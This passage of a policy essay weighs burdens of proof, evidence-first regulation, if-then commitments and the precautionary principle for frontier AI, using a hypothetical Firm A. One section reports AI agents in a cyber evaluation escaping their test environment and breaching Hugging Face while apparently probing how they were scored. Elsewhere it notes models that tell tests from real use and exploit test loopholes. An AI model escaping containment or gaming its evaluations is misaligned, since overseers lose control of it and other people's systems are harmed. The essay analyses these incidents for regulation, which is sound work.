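Medicine has a worked example, based on real data, of setting a standard of proof according to the harm that errors would do. By convention, an ineffective drug must have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. This figure corresponds to the share of dangerous models that pass the invented safety test, which was 40% or 20%. Regulators generally use 2.5% whether the disease is mild or fatal.

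Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the figure should be for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States. An earlier working paper with the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method, which measures the harm from each kind of error in lost health rather than money. The harm from approving a useless drug is its side effects, which the working paper puts at 0.07 per patient on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). The harm from rejecting a drug that works is the severity of the disease it would have treated, which the paper calculates from deaths and disability in 2010 as 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

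The model assumes an even chance that the drug works. It also counts harm during the trial, either to participants who take an ineffective drug or to everyone else waiting for an effective one. It then finds the trial size and pass mark with the lowest total expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, the best trial would let an ineffective drug pass 27.9% of the time, eleven times the conventional rate. The figure is 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.2% for prostate cancer, where the conventional rate is therefore too lenient. The published version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

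Applying *R*/(*R* + *A*) to the working paper's figures gives a threshold of 0.71/0.78, or 91%, for pancreatic cancer. A regulator should approve the drug unless it is at least 91% sure that the drug does not work, because patients have so little to lose. For prostate cancer, the threshold is about 42%. The threshold for the invented frontier model was 0.99%, because a wrongful approval was assumed to do a hundred times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

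The study makes some strong simplifications, such as giving every drug the same cost of side effects. It still takes both costs from public health statistics, and no comparable statistics exist for catastrophes caused by AI. Patients with pancreatic cancer also stand to gain from a looser standard and would bear most of the risk themselves, but if Firm A's model helped someone start a pandemic, most of the victims would be people who had never used it.

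Drug regulators have begun to consider the approach. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) keeps 2.5% as the usual figure for conventional trials. It also discusses a test of success that minimises the expected loss from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. This test could take account of how serious the disease is and what other treatments exist. The draft does not bind the agency or drug companies.

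### When the probabilities are in dispute

A regulator who accepted a single value for *p* would not need to assign a burden of proof, because the prior and the threshold would already determine the outcome if nobody submitted evidence. Without evidence, *p* would stay at the prior, and the regulator would compare that with the threshold. If the threshold were 0.99%, an untested model would fail with a prior of 3% and pass with a prior of 0.5%.

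Firm A's regulator has no agreed prior. The table below shows what three experts should believe after seeing the result of the better of the two tests, which 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones pass.

| Prior probability that the model is dangerous | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| 3% | 0.65% | 33% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 46% |

If the model fails, even the most optimistic expert's estimate ends up above the 0.99% threshold, and the regulator should refuse it regardless of who has the burden. If the model passes, the most pessimistic expert's estimate is still slightly above the threshold and the others are below it. The outcome then depends on who has the burden, because Firm A loses if it must persuade all three experts and wins if the government must do so.

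The regulator could try to avoid this by averaging the priors. But Stone argues that when nobody has a sound basis for choosing between competing accounts of a danger, treating them as equally likely is as arbitrary as assuming the worst. A burden of persuasion makes averaging unnecessary by specifying which side's doubts are enough to block the other. That choice is also a judgment about values, but a legislature can make it openly, before anyone knows which company will benefit.

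A reversed burden needs some limit on whose doubts count. If Firm A had to persuade everyone, a single expert with a prior of 50% could block almost any model. Under drug law, the standard is what qualified experts could responsibly conclude. The burden also matters less when the evidence is better. If no more than 18% of dangerous models could pass the test, a pass would lower the estimate of even the expert who started at 5% to below the threshold, and all three would agree.

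Disagreement about the costs can matter as much as disagreement about the probabilities. If a wrongful approval would cost $100 billion rather than $1 trillion, the threshold rises to about 9%, and Firm A's model qualifies on every expert's estimate without any test. A law that does not define the acceptable level of risk therefore leaves most of the decision to whoever applies it, even if it clearly assigns the burden of proof.

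### Who holds the evidence

The best argument for putting the burden on developers is that they have the evidence or can get it most easily. If the government must prove danger, a developer that suspects a problem may do better not to investigate, because any test it runs could produce evidence for the government's case. A reversed burden removes that incentive, because the developer loses if it has no evidence to offer.

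A reversed burden also tempts developers to repeat tests until they get a favourable result. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a test, and each attempt is independent. Its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is about 67%. A regulator that initially put the probability of danger at 3%, and heard only that the model had passed, would lower its estimate to 0.65%. If it knew that the developer had tried five times and would have reported any pass, its estimate should be about 2%. The American requirement for full reports of drug investigations addresses the same problem, and a reversed burden for AI would need something similar.

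The argument from information supports a burden of production more strongly than a burden of persuasion. Firm A can hand over every test result it has, and experts may still disagree about what novices could do in a real laboratory. Firm A then no longer has an advantage in information, so making it lose requires another justification, such as that a wrongful approval would do much more harm than a wrongful refusal. Governments also know some things that developers do not. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are seeking biological weapons and what has stopped them so far, and Firm A cannot fairly be expected to produce that evidence.

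*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out conditions for giving developers a related responsibility, mainly that of working out which safety practices are adequate. This is not quite the same as the burden of persuasion in court. The paper compares two forms of regulation. In one, the government writes precise safety rules. In the other, the developer chooses its own methods and submits a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough, and the system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing.

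Buhl and colleagues prefer the second approach when experts cannot specify rules that would reliably reduce the risk, when rules are slow to change, and when developers know much more than regulators. Its higher cost is easier to justify if the activity is very risky and the requirement covers only a few developers that can afford it. They think most of these conditions are likely to hold for frontier AI, because the technology changes quickly, expertise is concentrated in the companies, and only a handful of well-funded firms work at the frontier. They are unsure whether the number of firms will stay small.

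They are more cautious about whether frontier AI is risky enough, calling this only "possible". Experts disagree about the danger, they write, but it is difficult to rule out a high risk from future systems. A legislature therefore cannot confirm that this condition is met before it decides who bears the burden of proof. Someone who doubts the danger could accept the rest of their analysis and still want the burden to fall on the government.

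Buhl and colleagues also see a danger in relying on developers' knowledge. Regulators who no longer have to work out for themselves what adequate safety requires may build up less expertise and depend more on the industry for information. This could increase the information advantage that was a reason for giving developers the burden of proof, and leave regulators less able to tell a sound safety case from a weak one.

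## Evidence-first regulation and its critics

Evidence-first regulation is the view that restrictions should follow credible evidence of risk, and that governments should meanwhile use policy to produce that evidence. It leaves the burden of proof for most restrictions on the government. The view gained support in 2024 during the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Scholars then worked with him on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

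People who call for evidence first do not all want the same thing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the most detailed critique of the view, quotes Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who would leave existing rules alone until researchers understand what risk AI adds. It also quotes a 2024 essay in which Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen other researchers ask for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policy. Five of the seventeen, including Bommasani, worked on the California report. The essay's position is easier to defend than Casado's, because it gives governments plenty to do while the evidence is thin.

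### Evidence as the basis for rules

Supporters of evidence-first regulation argue that limits on a general-purpose model deprive people of useful things and may not reduce the danger. Whether they do depends on *marginal risk*, the additional risk that AI poses compared with existing technology such as search engines. The evidence of marginal risk is still partial for biological attacks and loss of control, but governments can obtain much of what is missing through cheap measures that don't stop anyone from releasing a model. Supporters conclude that governments should take those measures now and restrict models only for risks that the evidence supports.

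An uplift study measures the marginal risk of Firm A's model. If 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with the internet alone and 12% complete it with the model, the model adds two percentage points. But if each of ten successive models adds two points, a regulator who compares each one only with its predecessor will see ten small steps while the success rate climbs by twenty points. A fixed baseline shows how much danger has built up. The regulator also needs to know what rival models already offer, because refusing Firm A achieves little if novices can get the same help elsewhere.

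Evidence-first regulation can allow restrictions before anyone is harmed, depending on what counts as evidence. Health officials usually want randomised trials or observational data, but economic policymakers also accept theory, including macroeconomic forecasts. Under the economic standard, laboratory results and a well-supported model of an attack could justify a restriction on AI. Requiring the equivalent of a clinical trial might rule out restrictions until an attack had happened.

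To produce evidence, supporters want developers and outside experts to test models before release, and to disclose who paid the testers, how much time and access they had, and whether they could publish unfavourable results. They want companies to tell the public about their safety practices, and someone to collect reports of harm after release. They also want legal protection for outside researchers, because a researcher who bypasses a model's safeguards to study how criminals might misuse it usually breaks the developer's terms of service and risks a ban or a lawsuit. Disclosure and audit laws can implement some of these proposals.

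### What the state owes the people it restricts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue on political grounds that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that bans open-weight models restricts companies and researchers, so it owes them a reason they could accept. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI do not supply such a reason.

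The probability of extinction from AI can't be calculated from past cases, because there are none. Astronomers can work out the risk from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and they vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament lasting several months, in which participants tried to persuade each other but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

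A government cannot solve this by trusting whoever has forecast best in the past. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, reliably showing that the other forecaster was better would take about 100 million forecasts.

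This is a good argument against basing a law on an estimate of extinction risk. It is weaker against a restriction on Firm A, because researchers have tested several steps of a biological attack. It also counts against some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusions. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader commenting on the essay asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. In a reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends forecasts because stated probabilities make people accountable for being wrong. That defence works better for forecasts of AI progress, which can soon be checked against events, than for forecasts of extinction.

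People who disagree about a probability can still agree on a policy. If a wrongful approval would cost $1 trillion, as assumed earlier, the expected loss from releasing Firm A's model is $1 billion even at the lowest expert estimate of the risk, 0.1%. Extra monitoring that cost $20 million and cut the danger by a tenth would then save $100 million in expectation, so all the experts should support it. A refusal that gave up $10 billion in benefits would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 1%, and the experts disagree about whether it is. The demand for justification is therefore easier to meet for a cheap precaution than for a ban.

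The principle is less convincing as a reason to leave developers alone. A pandemic would kill people who had no say in the model's release and who could reasonably reject the belief that it was safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government coerces people when it forbids something, not when it permits it. That distinction matters, but permission still isn't neutral, because the government also has a duty to protect the people Firm A puts at risk.

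### Resilience instead of prevention

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose *resilience*, a system's capacity to deal with harm, as the main response to catastrophic risk. Governments build resilience before anything goes wrong by making attacks harder to carry out and less damaging.

Much of the case concerns where defences work best. A marketer and a fraudster may ask a model for the same persuasive email, and nothing in the request distinguishes them. The model could prevent this misuse only by refusing both, which would make it less useful. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud instead. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and control access to dangerous materials and equipment. All these defences also work against attackers who don't use AI.

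Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with *nonproliferation*, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences and bans on open weights. They think these policies would fail because the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. If only a few companies can build advanced models, a flaw in one model may affect thousands of products, and few outsiders have the access they need for safety research. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, estimates that nonproliferation can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most.

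They also point to past restrictions on computing. The American government once put export controls on encryption software and proposed guaranteeing the state a way to read private messages. Courts and later administrations rolled these restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that computer security was poor at first, when teenagers could bring down major websites. They argue that defenders caught up through better software and rewards for finding flaws, without anyone restricting access to computers.

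A delay of a few months could still be valuable if hospitals or DNA suppliers used the time to improve their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this reasoning for voluntary testing before release, so delay can complement efforts to build resilience.

An increase in attempts can also outweigh a partial defence. If a model makes attempts twenty times as common and screening catches nine in ten, twice as many get through as with neither the model nor the screening. Narayanan and Kapoor describe governments' record on resilience so far as "underwhelming", which they blame partly on how hard it is for American agencies to act together. A government that allows a risky release because society could build good defences is relying on defences that do not yet exist.

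Their support for open models has a further difficulty. They think policymakers should prefer measures that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are false. Most of their proposals meet this standard, including early warning systems and whistleblower protections. They admit that promoting open-weight models does not, because it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still recommend it cautiously, and ask governments to be ready to change course. But nobody can recall published weights, so changing course would affect only later models.

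### Biased evidence and the evidence dilemma

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that the existing evidence is a skewed sample. A government that relies on it alone will systematically miss some problems.

The evidence is skewed partly by what companies disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the fault without publishing a report on its causes. The evidence is also skewed by what is easy to measure. Developers can easily spot a model that insults a demographic group, but subtler bias in how it describes people is harder to find and has persisted despite their efforts. Many tests designed to measure harmlessness turned out mostly to measure general capability. Industry also employs and funds many of the researchers, and other industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

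Casper and colleagues direct that last charge at the 2024 essay. Five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had company ties that the essay did not disclose. The authors should have disclosed them, and several have since listed their interests in print. The ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not refute it. Narayanan, who is one of the seventeen but not one of those five, reaches similar conclusions.

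Casper and colleagues' more useful point is the distinction between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they think ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules reduce it, and because it would be circular to demand evidence before requiring companies to disclose evidence.

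"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes fifteen goals for process regulation. Developers would register frontier models with the government, including those they never release. They would assess the risks, commission independent assessments, keep records of their security and shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. Without such duties, companies have a reason not to write things down. Lawyers commonly warn businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw may end up in front of a jury, so a company that is careful about liability may know less about its own product than one that isn't.

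Opponents object that these duties are a burden and could lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to meet the most demanding of them, and that if disclosure leads to stricter rules, it will be because people found the information persuasive. The second reply is strong, since anyone who wants evidence to guide policy can't object to that outcome. But the two kinds of rule are less distinct than they look. If the law required an independent assessment before release, and the assessment took three months, the law would in effect ban Firm A from releasing its model for three months.

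The critics are much closer to Bommasani's group than to Casado on process rules. The critics and Bommasani's group would both make Firm A's test results available and have outsiders check them. They differ in emphasis on what to do if the results remain inconclusive, and neither offers a rule for deciding whether Firm A may release its model.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes this choice between acting too early and waiting too long as the evidence dilemma in both its 2025 and 2026 editions. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor helped to write the 2026 edition, and Narayanan advised on it, so the dispute is more about how to act on the evidence than about the state of it. Bengio and colleagues also report in that edition that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

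This weakens the premise that governments can get the evidence they need by asking for it, and the time research takes weakens it further. If a good study takes nine months and a new model appears every four, the model studied will have been replaced twice by the time the results are ready. More funding can speed up research, but regulators may still have to judge each new model from evidence about older ones.

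### If-then commitments

One compromise is to agree now on rules that will take effect only if a stated capability appears. Holden Karnofsky calls these *if-then commitments* in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under his proposal, each commitment names a capability and the safeguards a developer must have ready once a model reaches it, and the developer will delay deployment if necessary. For example, a developer might promise to keep a model's weights private and monitor every customer if the model substantially helps novices to make a weapon.

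If-then commitments appeal to both sides because nobody has to agree on when the danger will arrive. Someone who expects a dangerous model next year can sign the same commitment as someone who thinks one will never arrive, and the sceptic expects never to have to act on it. Bommasani's group proposed something similar in 2024, a "blueprint" matching possible developments to policy responses. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* noted that the blueprint closely resembled if-then commitments, which were developed by people worried about catastrophic risk.

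Who sets the trigger for safeguards matters, and so does its wording. Most existing commitments are voluntary, so a developer chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides whether its model has reached the threshold, with money at stake each time. A legislature could set the trigger instead, but it would need technical expertise that is concentrated in the companies. If safeguards are required only when a model *has* a dangerous capability, inconclusive tests do not trigger them. Requiring safeguards when the developer *cannot rule out* the capability, as Anthropic in effect did for Claude Opus 4, puts the burden of proof on the developer, because inconclusive tests are then enough to trigger them.

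The trigger also has to go off early enough to leave time for testing and safeguards. Suppose that a model becomes unacceptably dangerous once 20% of novices can complete a key laboratory task with its help, and that this share rises by two percentage points a month as models improve. If an uplift study takes two months and building safeguards takes another three, the trigger must be ten points below the danger level, at 10%. If the share rises by only one point a month, the trigger can be 15%. If it rises by four, the margin is the full twenty points, so developers need the safeguards already. The sceptic and the pessimist can therefore agree on the form of a commitment and still disagree about where to set the trigger. A sudden jump in capability would make any of these margins too small.

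*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would turn if-then commitments into an agreement between states. It includes the objection that this means racing "to the brink" and hoping to stop there. Experience partly supports the worry that people will ignore a trigger once it is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes promises a cautious person might have made in 2020, such as pausing if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. Models have since done that or come close, and development has continued. But no company made that promise in 2020, and "what looks like" deception is so vague that a harmless error might qualify. A workable commitment needs a precise test, a prepared response and somebody other than the developer with the power to enforce it.

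### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for skill at cyberattacks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that several hundred agents had taken part. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

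In June, a supporter of evidence-first regulation could cite Bengio and colleagues' judgment that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. The evidence on cyberattacks was stronger, so that supporter would have backed better security for companies such as Hugging Face, along with more testing, incident reports and protection for outside researchers, but would have opposed requiring developers to get permission before testing models internally. Narayanan and Kapoor had a particular reason to oppose such a requirement. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarises their view that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.

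Casper and colleagues' proposals would have regulated more of what OpenAI did internally. OpenAI would have had to register the model even though it had not released it, describe its security measures, document how it would shut the model down and report serious incidents promptly. These duties might have exposed a weak test environment or shortened the delay before OpenAI identified its agents. But they would not have required the environment to be secure, so OpenAI could have complied and still had a breach. Under strong precaution, OpenAI would have had to show, before starting the evaluation, that it could contain the agents. Even that might not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI could have made an honest case for an isolation system that later proved inadequate.

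The breach counts against the claim that risks arise only at deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that agents able to reach the internet were in effect deployed, but then rules on deployment have to cover internal use and testing too. The incident also shows that collecting evidence can be dangerous. Evidence-first regulation calls for more evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and this harm came from one. An if-then commitment triggered by the result of that test would have taken effect too late, because the agents attacked Hugging Face before anyone had a result. Safeguards would have been needed before the test, based on earlier and weaker signs.

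After July, the evidence-first case for a legal standard for containing models during tests is strong. Narayanan and Kapoor list three features that make a government intervention extraordinary, and so harder to justify: it responds to anticipated harm, it burdens people who are not directly responsible, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. A containment standard passed by a legislature now would have none of these features, because the harm has already happened and the rule would bind the companies that run the tests. Casper and colleagues' reason for postponing substantive rules is also much weaker here, because the failure is now documented.

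The breach justifies much less than a general ban on frontier models. It does not show that a model can permanently escape human control, and it is one incident among an unknown number of evaluations, most of which may have been harmless. Judging policies by a disaster that happened also favours precaution, because nobody investigates the useful tests that a stricter rule would have prevented.

For Firm A, the breach provides no new evidence about whether novices could use its model to make a weapon, so the arguments for and against release are almost unchanged. But the firm had planned to keep using the model internally during a three-month delay while it built filters. A regulator who was willing to trust that arrangement in June should now ask Firm A how it isolates the model, who is monitoring it, and how quickly they could shut it down.

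## The objection that precaution forbids every option

A regulator who delays Firm A's model to protect the public may also endanger people who would have been safer with the model. Cass Sunstein based the best-known objection to strong precaution on this problem, first in *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002), then at greater length in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003). He accepts the weak principle but rejects a rule that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

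### Sunstein's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Strong precaution forbids any step that creates a plausible risk of serious harm.
2. Allowing a new activity often creates such a risk.
3. Restricting the activity often creates such a risk too.
4. So do the compromises between allowing and restricting it.
5. In these cases, strong precaution therefore forbids every option, including doing nothing.

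Sunstein points out that if precautions against every remote danger would impoverish a country, the principle ought to forbid those precautions, because poverty is also a danger. He concludes that the principle "leads in no direction at all", which goes further than the complaint that precaution is expensive.

The third premise needs the most support, and Sunstein gives three reasons for it. Restrictions can deprive people of benefits, as when strict testing keeps a good drug from patients. They can also lead people to switch to something worse. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and American officials feared that a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water would force water companies to close, leaving people to dig wells with even more arsenic. Finally, richer people tend to be healthier, so a costly rule may cause deaths by making people poorer.

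The arsenic rule shows how this last effect could matter. It would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between about five and more than 100 lives. Sunstein cites estimates that every $7 million to $50 million in regulatory costs leads to one death, which implies between 4 and 29 deaths a year from the rule. On the least favourable figures, the rule would have killed more people than it saved. Researchers dispute whether the effect exists at all, and Sunstein doesn't endorse any of the estimates. But regulators who apply the precautionary principle can't ignore them, because the principle tells them to act on speculative evidence.

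Sunstein thinks that so many people find guidance in the principle because they see only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice the harm a new technology might do and overlook the good it might do. They worry more about vivid dangers, such as plane crashes, than about less vivid ones, such as heat waves. They also neglect the side effects of precautions. During the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, some people drove more as a precaution, which probably increased the danger they were in.

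These biases may explain support for a restriction, but they don't show that the restriction is wrong. They can also work against precaution. Sunstein grants that officials can be short-sighted and that people are often unrealistically optimistic. No AI-assisted pandemic has happened, so nobody remembers one, while many politicians can vividly imagine a rival country taking the lead in AI.

### What blocking Firm A's release could cause

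Suppose the government blocks Firm A's model. The most obvious harm is that medical researchers must work with weaker models, which delays some treatments. A three-month delay would only postpone most of the benefits, but a patient who dies before a treatment arrives gets no benefit from it.

Blocking a model might also weaken cyber defence. A model that can find weaknesses in software could help a hospital repair its systems before criminals break in. If criminals already have comparable tools, blocking the model hurts only the defenders, but if they don't, releasing it might help criminals more than hospitals. The government could reduce the harm to defenders by letting hospitals and software companies use the model while keeping it from the public.

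Blocking release could also concentrate power. If Firm A keeps using the model internally, it has a capability that nobody else has, and outsiders can see little of that use. It could use the model to build the next one faster, or to find flaws in other companies' systems. Giving hospitals limited access would spread the benefits a little, but Firm A would still choose who gets them unless the government set the terms. A ban on internal use would prevent this, but it would also stop Firm A from studying the model's faults.

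All of these harms are plausible enough to count under the rule Sunstein attacks, so his conclusion holds for that rule. If the rule covered only catastrophic risks, the medical harm from delaying one model for three months probably would not count. A successful attack on a country's hospitals or power supply might count, and so might a less careful developer or a hostile state taking the lead.

### The competition argument

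According to the competition argument, a restriction can increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Several developers are close in capability, so if a rule holds back only the careful ones, a careless company or a hostile state will reach the next level first, and the world will be less safe than if the careful developers had carried on.

The break-even calculation for Firm A assumed that refusal would remove the danger. Let *q* be the probability of catastrophe if the government refuses release, while *p* is still the probability if it allows release. With *B* as the value of releasing now and *L* as the loss from a catastrophe, release has the higher expected value if

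*p* < *q* + *B*/*L*.

When *B*/*L* is 1% and *q* is zero, the threshold is 1%, as before. It rises to 1.5% if *q* is 0.5%, and it exceeds 5% if *q* is above 4%, which makes release the better choice even on the most pessimistic expert's estimate of *p*. The competition argument is therefore a claim about *q*, and anyone who makes it needs evidence for *q* as good as the evidence they demand for *p*. For example, a critic who dismisses a 5% chance of an AI-assisted pandemic as speculation needs more than an assumption to support a 4% chance of catastrophe from falling behind.

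For Firm A, the case for a high *q* depends on how long the delay lasts. Its rival is six months behind, so a three-month delay would leave Firm A ahead. Firm A can also keep developing its next model during the delay, although lost sales would eventually reduce its research budget. An indefinite ban would give the rival the lead, but that would increase the danger only if the rival were less careful than Firm A or more willing to misuse the model.

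Releasing a model can also reduce a developer's lead, because competitors can train on the model's outputs. If Firm A publishes the weights, every rival has the model at once. Someone who wants Firm A to stay ahead of a hostile state therefore has reason to want fast development and secure storage, but much less reason to want public release. Acting on that position makes the concentration of power worse.

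A lead also protects the public only if the company uses some of it for safety work. If Firm A can never stop for three months because its rival might catch up, its lead gives it no time for extra testing. The rival can use the same argument to justify its own haste. Suppose each company gains customers by skipping three months of safety work, and each time one does so the chance of catastrophe rises by one percentage point. Most of that extra danger falls on other people, so both companies may skip the work, even if each would accept the delay provided the other did too.

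The usual reply is that the government should apply the same rule to both companies. A national law can cover every developer that sells in the country, wherever it is based, and a foreign company that wants access to a large market has a reason to comply. If the same law binds Firm A's rival, the rival no longer gains an advantage from Firm A's delay. The competition argument then supports a general rule and counts only against rules that single out one company.

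A national law will not stop a foreign state from building a model for its own armed forces, or a developer abroad from publishing weights for anyone to download. Those cases need international agreement. Past agreements have put pressure on countries to join. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. AI is harder to police, because people can copy weights in secret and a better training method leaves no physical evidence for inspectors. Large training runs are easier to detect because they need so many specialised chips, but governments would still have to trust one another about smaller runs and what happens inside data centres.

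Such an agreement could take years, and Firm A's regulator has to decide now. A single three-month delay doesn't require an agreement, because Firm A would keep its lead. An indefinite ban, or a three-month delay for every future model, is much harder to justify without a way to hold back foreign rivals. The competition argument is therefore strong against long restrictions on one country's developers but weak against a single short delay.

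### Making a precaution pass its own test

Alan Randall thinks Sunstein attacks an unusual version of the principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall says the argument tacitly assumes that any risk at all triggers precaution, and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions of the principle require a severe danger, and in many past cases the danger from doing nothing was clearly greater. Randall's reply refutes the claim that precaution always forbids every option, but it does not settle cases where both sides claim severe danger, as they do over frontier AI.

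Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, examines several other replies and finds them inadequate. One is to require a minimum level of evidence before the principle applies. This screens out fanciful dangers, but the principle again forbids every option once the evidence that the precaution itself causes harm reaches the same level. Another is to consider only the danger that prompted the decision. On this view, a doctor who gives antibiotics before surgery as a precaution against infection can ignore the growth of resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to ignore a plausible and significant harm, and the reply seems to confirm Sunstein's suspicion that precaution works only for people who look at one danger at a time.

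Some defenders argue that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. That seems to count against Firm A, which would cause harm if it released a dangerous model. But a government that bans the model is also acting, as Steel points out, and may cause harm by doing so. If the duty not to cause harm comes first, it constrains the government too.

Steel answers that a precaution must be proportionate, and he divides proportionality into two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against that precaution. *Efficiency* means that a government should prefer the less costly of the consistent precautions.

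Some versions of the principle fail the consistency test immediately. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review of Steel's book, mentions a possible condition under which precaution applies if nobody has proved beyond reasonable doubt that a technology does *not* cause the harm. Nobody can prove that about Firm A's model, or prove that banning the model would not lead to a catastrophe, so precaution would apply to the ban as well.

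A more demanding version of the principle might restrict an action only if researchers have tested at least some of the steps by which it could cause mass deaths. Virology tests and uplift studies provide such evidence about release. No comparable evidence connects a three-month delay to mass deaths, particularly while Firm A still has its lead, so this version can consistently recommend the delay. An indefinite ban on Firm A alone is harder to justify, because if tests showed that the rival's safeguards were much weaker, the evidence that supports the ban might also count against it. On grounds of efficiency, the government should prefer release through an interface with strong filters if it would protect the public as well as the delay would, because patients would not have to wait.

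If the evidence of catastrophe is equally good on both sides, no version of the principle can consistently recommend either refusal or release. A government could raise the required level of evidence until only one danger qualified, but officials could choose the level to suit the option they already preferred. Steel accepts that the principle sometimes cannot justify an action, and he gives the example of preventive war. If no version consistently supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the principle could not justify the invasion. If the principle could not justify either option for Firm A, whatever rule already applied would govern the decision.

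A burden of proof can supply that rule, because it determines which side loses when neither proves its case. One option remains open whoever bears the burden, so Sunstein's argument does not show that reversing it is paralyzing. The philosopher Martin Peterson has a separate, formal argument that precaution conflicts with rational choice. Sunstein can still ask why Firm A should have to prove that release is safe when the government does not have to prove that refusal is safe. Supporters of a reversed burden need an answer, such as that wrongful approval would do far more damage than wrongful refusal, or that Firm A holds most of the evidence.

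### Choosing the best worst case

Another way to limit the principle is to apply it only when it makes sense to use *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is best. Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option will yield either 7 or 6 and another either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, because 6 is better than 5, even if the second were almost certain to yield 15.

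In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the precautionary principle to cases that meet conditions he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

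Firm A's case meets some of these conditions. Experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 5%, a pandemic would be unacceptable, and each step towards one is of a familiar kind. It is less clear that people care little about the gains. In a survey of climate ethics, Gardiner (2004) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that permanently losing 2% of national income would delay the doubling of American incomes from 2060 to 2062. A three-month delay to one model would probably be just as hard to notice in long-run national income, but it could matter more than anything else to a patient with a fatal disease. Jonathan Aldred, another defender of maximin, argues that some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary gain can outweigh them. That is plausible when the gain is money, but much less so when lives are at risk either way.

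Maximin also fails if delay could cause a catastrophe. The table below sets the value of releasing now at 1 and the loss from a catastrophe at 100.

| What happens | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe either way | 1 | 0 |
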